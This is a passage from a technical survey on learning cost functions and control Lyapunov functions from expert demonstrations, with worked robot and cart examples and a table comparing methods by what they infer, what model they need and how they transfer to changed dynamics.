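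No such result exists for CLFs, and one can't simply pool recordings from several plants to fit a single V. The value function of a fixed cost changes with the plant, so recordings from different plants would impose conflicting requirements on V.

If imitation is the only aim, the ambiguity hardly matters. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* accepts it, noting that doing nothing is optimal for both of the costs a² and a⁴, where a is the input. Its convex program finds a cost and a value function that make the recorded inputs as close to optimal as possible. As the number of recordings and the degree of the polynomials grow, the performance gap between the expert and the estimated policy vanishes, but the cost converges to the true one only when no other candidate fits. In a pendulum test, the resulting policies also handled unfamiliar states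 and model errors better than behaviour cloning did.

The method does not repeatedly solve a control problem, so CLFs are not the only way to avoid that computation. But it needs the transition probabilities and a list of cost features. It also assumes discounted costs, so an optimal policy may not be stable.

### Fitting the value function and reading off the cost

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, had already combined features of the two approaches. They fit a function of the state directly to the data, as a CLF learner does, and their result includes a cost, as in IRL. They point out that control theorists had long designed a CLF first and worked out its cost afterwards, but without using data.

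Their method works for a special class of control problems. Left alone, the system moves from state x to x′ with probability p(x′|x). The controller may replace these probabilities with others, π(x′|x), and pays

q(x) + Σ π(x′|x) log(π(x′|x)/p(x′|x))

at each step. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the controller changes nothing and grows as it makes unlikely moves more common. If v is the value function, the optimal controller multiplies each p(x′|x) by exp(−v(x′)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting this into the Bellman equation, the discrete counterpart of the HJB equation, gives

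q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′))

for tasks that end at a target. So if p is known, v determines both the policy and the cost. The learner chooses v to make the recorded moves as probable as possible, which means minimising

Σ n_in(x) v(x) + Σ n_out(x) log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′))

where n_in and n_out count the recorded moves into and out of each state. This function is convex in v and has no constraints.

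Three states are enough to try it. A robot starts in a room A or a hallway B, and a run ends at a charging dock G, where v = 0. Without control, it stays in A or moves to B with probability ½ each, and from B it moves to A or G with probability ½ each. Suppose 40 recorded runs contain 60 moves from A, of which 40 go to B and 20 stay in A, and 50 moves from B, of which 40 go to G and 10 back to A. The learner minimises

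30v_A + 40v_B + 60 log(½e^(−v_A) + ½e^(−v_B)) + 50 log(½e^(−v_A) + ½)

and the minimum is at v_A = log 4 ≈ 1.39 and v_B = log 2 ≈ 0.69. One can also see this from the ratios. From B, the expert goes to G four times as often as to A although the drift favours neither, so exp(−v) must be four times as large at G. The formula for the cost then gives q_A ≈ 0.41 and q_B ≈ 0.22 per step, so the expert dislikes being in the room about twice as much as being in the hallway.

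Here v is also a certificate. Under the fitted policy, the expected decrease in v at each step equals the cost at that step, which is at least q. With finitely many states, a positive q everywhere outside the target therefore proves that the robot reaches the dock with probability 1. From A, it takes at most 1.39/0.22, or about 6, steps on average (the true average is 3.1). However, the fit does not guarantee that q is positive. If the expert had stayed in A in 60 per cent of the moves from there, q_A would be −0.18 and the argument would fail.

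Dvijotham and Todorov state that the policy determines v and q uniquely in these problems, but this needs a condition they don't mention. Suppose the robot always moves from A to B. The recordings then never show the expert choosing between B and another state, so v_B is free. Raising it moves cost from the room to the hallway (q_A = 1.39 − v_B and q_B = v_B − 0.47) without changing the policy. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for their agents when the reward depends only on the state. Any two states must be connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can both be reached in one step from some common state. Given enough distinct actions, this is also sufficient to identify the reward up to a constant.

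### How the method compared with inverse reinforcement learning

Dvijotham and Todorov compared their algorithm, OptV, with the IRL methods of Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Umar Syed and colleagues on grids with obstacles. The grids were ordinary control problems, so OptV had to approximate them with problems from its own class. All methods received the exact frequency with which the expert visited each state, as if from unlimited data.

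OptV was the fastest at every grid size. Its value function was very similar to the true one, whereas the one implied by Ng and Russell's method was quite different. Its policy had a cost 6 per cent above the optimum on the grid of size 9 and 0.3 per cent above it on the grid of size 40. The other two methods recovered the policy exactly, but not a cost. Maximum-entropy IRL gave the same answer as OptV here but took about 20 times as long, because it solves the control problem repeatedly.

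On an inverted pendulum, OptV's policy was practically optimal, with an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for Syed's. The test favoured OptV because the pendulum problem belonged to the class OptV is designed for, while the other methods had to choose from a coarse set of 10 or 70 actions. A related pendulum task used 12,000 recorded moves instead of exact frequencies. Fitting a separate value for each grid cell worked poorly there, but ten bell-shaped functions whose positions and widths adapted to the data recovered the value function quite accurately.

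The uniqueness comes from what the method assumes about the demonstrator. In continuous problems, the penalty on effort is |u|²/(2σ²), where σ is the size of the noise in the input. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, say the key restriction is that noise and control must act in the same directions. So the learner takes the effort weight from the noise rather than inferring it. But a person with steady hands doesn't necessarily dislike effort more, and if this assumption is wrong, the recovered q is wrong too.

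Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the idea to neural networks and ordinary actions. It fits a function Q(s,a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and computes the reward as Q minus the discounted value of the next state. This again avoids solving for the optimal policy under each candidate reward, but the method comes with no proof that the learned policy is stable.

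### Changing the plant

Return to the frictionless cart, with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u, and its CLF

V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²

If someone remounts the position sensor the wrong way round, dx₁/dt becomes −x₂. Where x₁ = −2x₂, the motor has no effect on dV/dt, which was −3x₂² on the old plant and is now +3x₂², so V is no longer a CLF. The old policy u = −x₁ − 2x₂, which follows from V with λ = 1, now lets the state grow as e^(0.41t).

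An engineer who has the cost x₁² + x₂² + u² can solve the control problem again for the new plant. The optimal policy changes from u = −x₁ − √3x₂ to u = x₁ − √3x₂, which stabilises the new plant. Even the exact value function of this cost on the old plant, √3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + √3x₂², is not a CLF for the new plant, so the learned CLF's failure there is not due to a poor fit. A value function depends on both the demonstrator's objective and the plant's dynamics, and only the objective carries over.

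Likewise, if the door to the robot's dock begins to stick, so that the uncontrolled probability of moving from B to G drops from 0.5 to 0.2, solving again with the old q predicts that the expert will get through on 68 per cent of attempts, while using the old v with the new probabilities predicts 50 per cent.

There is a way to rescue the CLF. The old plant, V and λ together determine a cost, and for the cart it works out, after doubling, as

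x₁² + 2x₂² + u²

Solving this on the new plant gives u = x₁ − 2x₂, which stabilizes the plant. A CLF can therefore transfer if the engineer first converts it into a cost, but only when the policy also meets the optimality condition λb > 2a.

The conversion also brings back IRL's ambiguity. With λ = ½, every V = Ax₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² gives the cart the same policy, but the state cost, x₁² + (4 − 2A)x₁x₂ + 2x₂², changes with A. It is positive for any A between 0.59 and 3.41. All these costs give the same policy when the sensor is remounted, but they would give different policies on a plant whose position also drifts by itself. Recordings from the old cart aren't enough to choose between them.

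Certificates do have practical advantages when a plant changes. An engineer can check V and the old policy against the new equations before running the plant, which would have caught the reversed sensor here. An inferred cost offers no comparable check for errors. If the change is small, the old policy may also need no recomputation. For instance, with gain 3 and V = x², the scalar plant stays certified for any drift below 3x.

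Experiments on transfer are scarce. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's reward on a damaged robot, but Tesfazgi and colleagues tested each learned CLF only on the plant they fitted it for.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table assumes that the engineer knows the new dynamics, or can at least try out policies on the new plant.

| Method | What it infers | Model needed | What is proved, and where | Main computation | When the dynamics change |
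|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | reward and policy | plant or simulator for trials | no stability result | reinforcement learning and a discriminator, in turns | retrain with the same reward |
| Palan and colleagues | linear policy and quadratic cost | A and B | global stability of the linear model, if Q is positive definite and the equations hold exactly | alternating convex problems | solve again with the same cost |
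| Havens and Hu | linear policy and quadratic Lyapunov function | A and B | global stability of the linear model | alternating or projected steps | check again, refit if it fails |
| SEDS and CLF-DM | velocity field, with an energy function in CLF-DM | none for the plan | the plan converges from everywhere, but not necessarily the arm | a constrained fit, or a fit and a correction at each step | keep the plan if the arm can still track it |
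| Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan | CLF | f, g and input limits | convergence from a level set inside a box | repeated semidefinite programs | check again, search again if it fails |
| Tesfazgi and colleagues, 2021 | CLF as a kernel expansion | f, g and the noise | V falls outside a small ball, if the state stays in the region | non-convex fit with a grid | check again, refit if it fails |
| Tesfazgi and colleagues, 2024 | polynomial V and λ | polynomial f and g, and the noise | global stability, if the program for λ has a solution | a few convex programs | check again, or convert to a cost if λb > 2a |
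| Yin and colleagues | neural policy and quadratic Lyapunov function | linear model | convergence from an ellipsoid, once the final weights pass | gradient training and a convex program, in turns | check again, retrain if it fails |
| Robey and colleagues | barrier function | f, g and limits on the state | the state stays in the certified set, if the data are dense enough | one convex program, or network training | check again, refit if it fails |
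| Dvijotham and Todorov | value function, cost and policy | uncontrolled dynamics | arrival at the target, if there are finitely many states and q is positive outside it | one convex fit without constraints | solve a linear equation with the same cost |
| *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* | cost weights and policy | transition probabilities and cost features | performance approaches the expert's as data and polynomial degree grow | one sum-of-squares program | solve again with the same cost |
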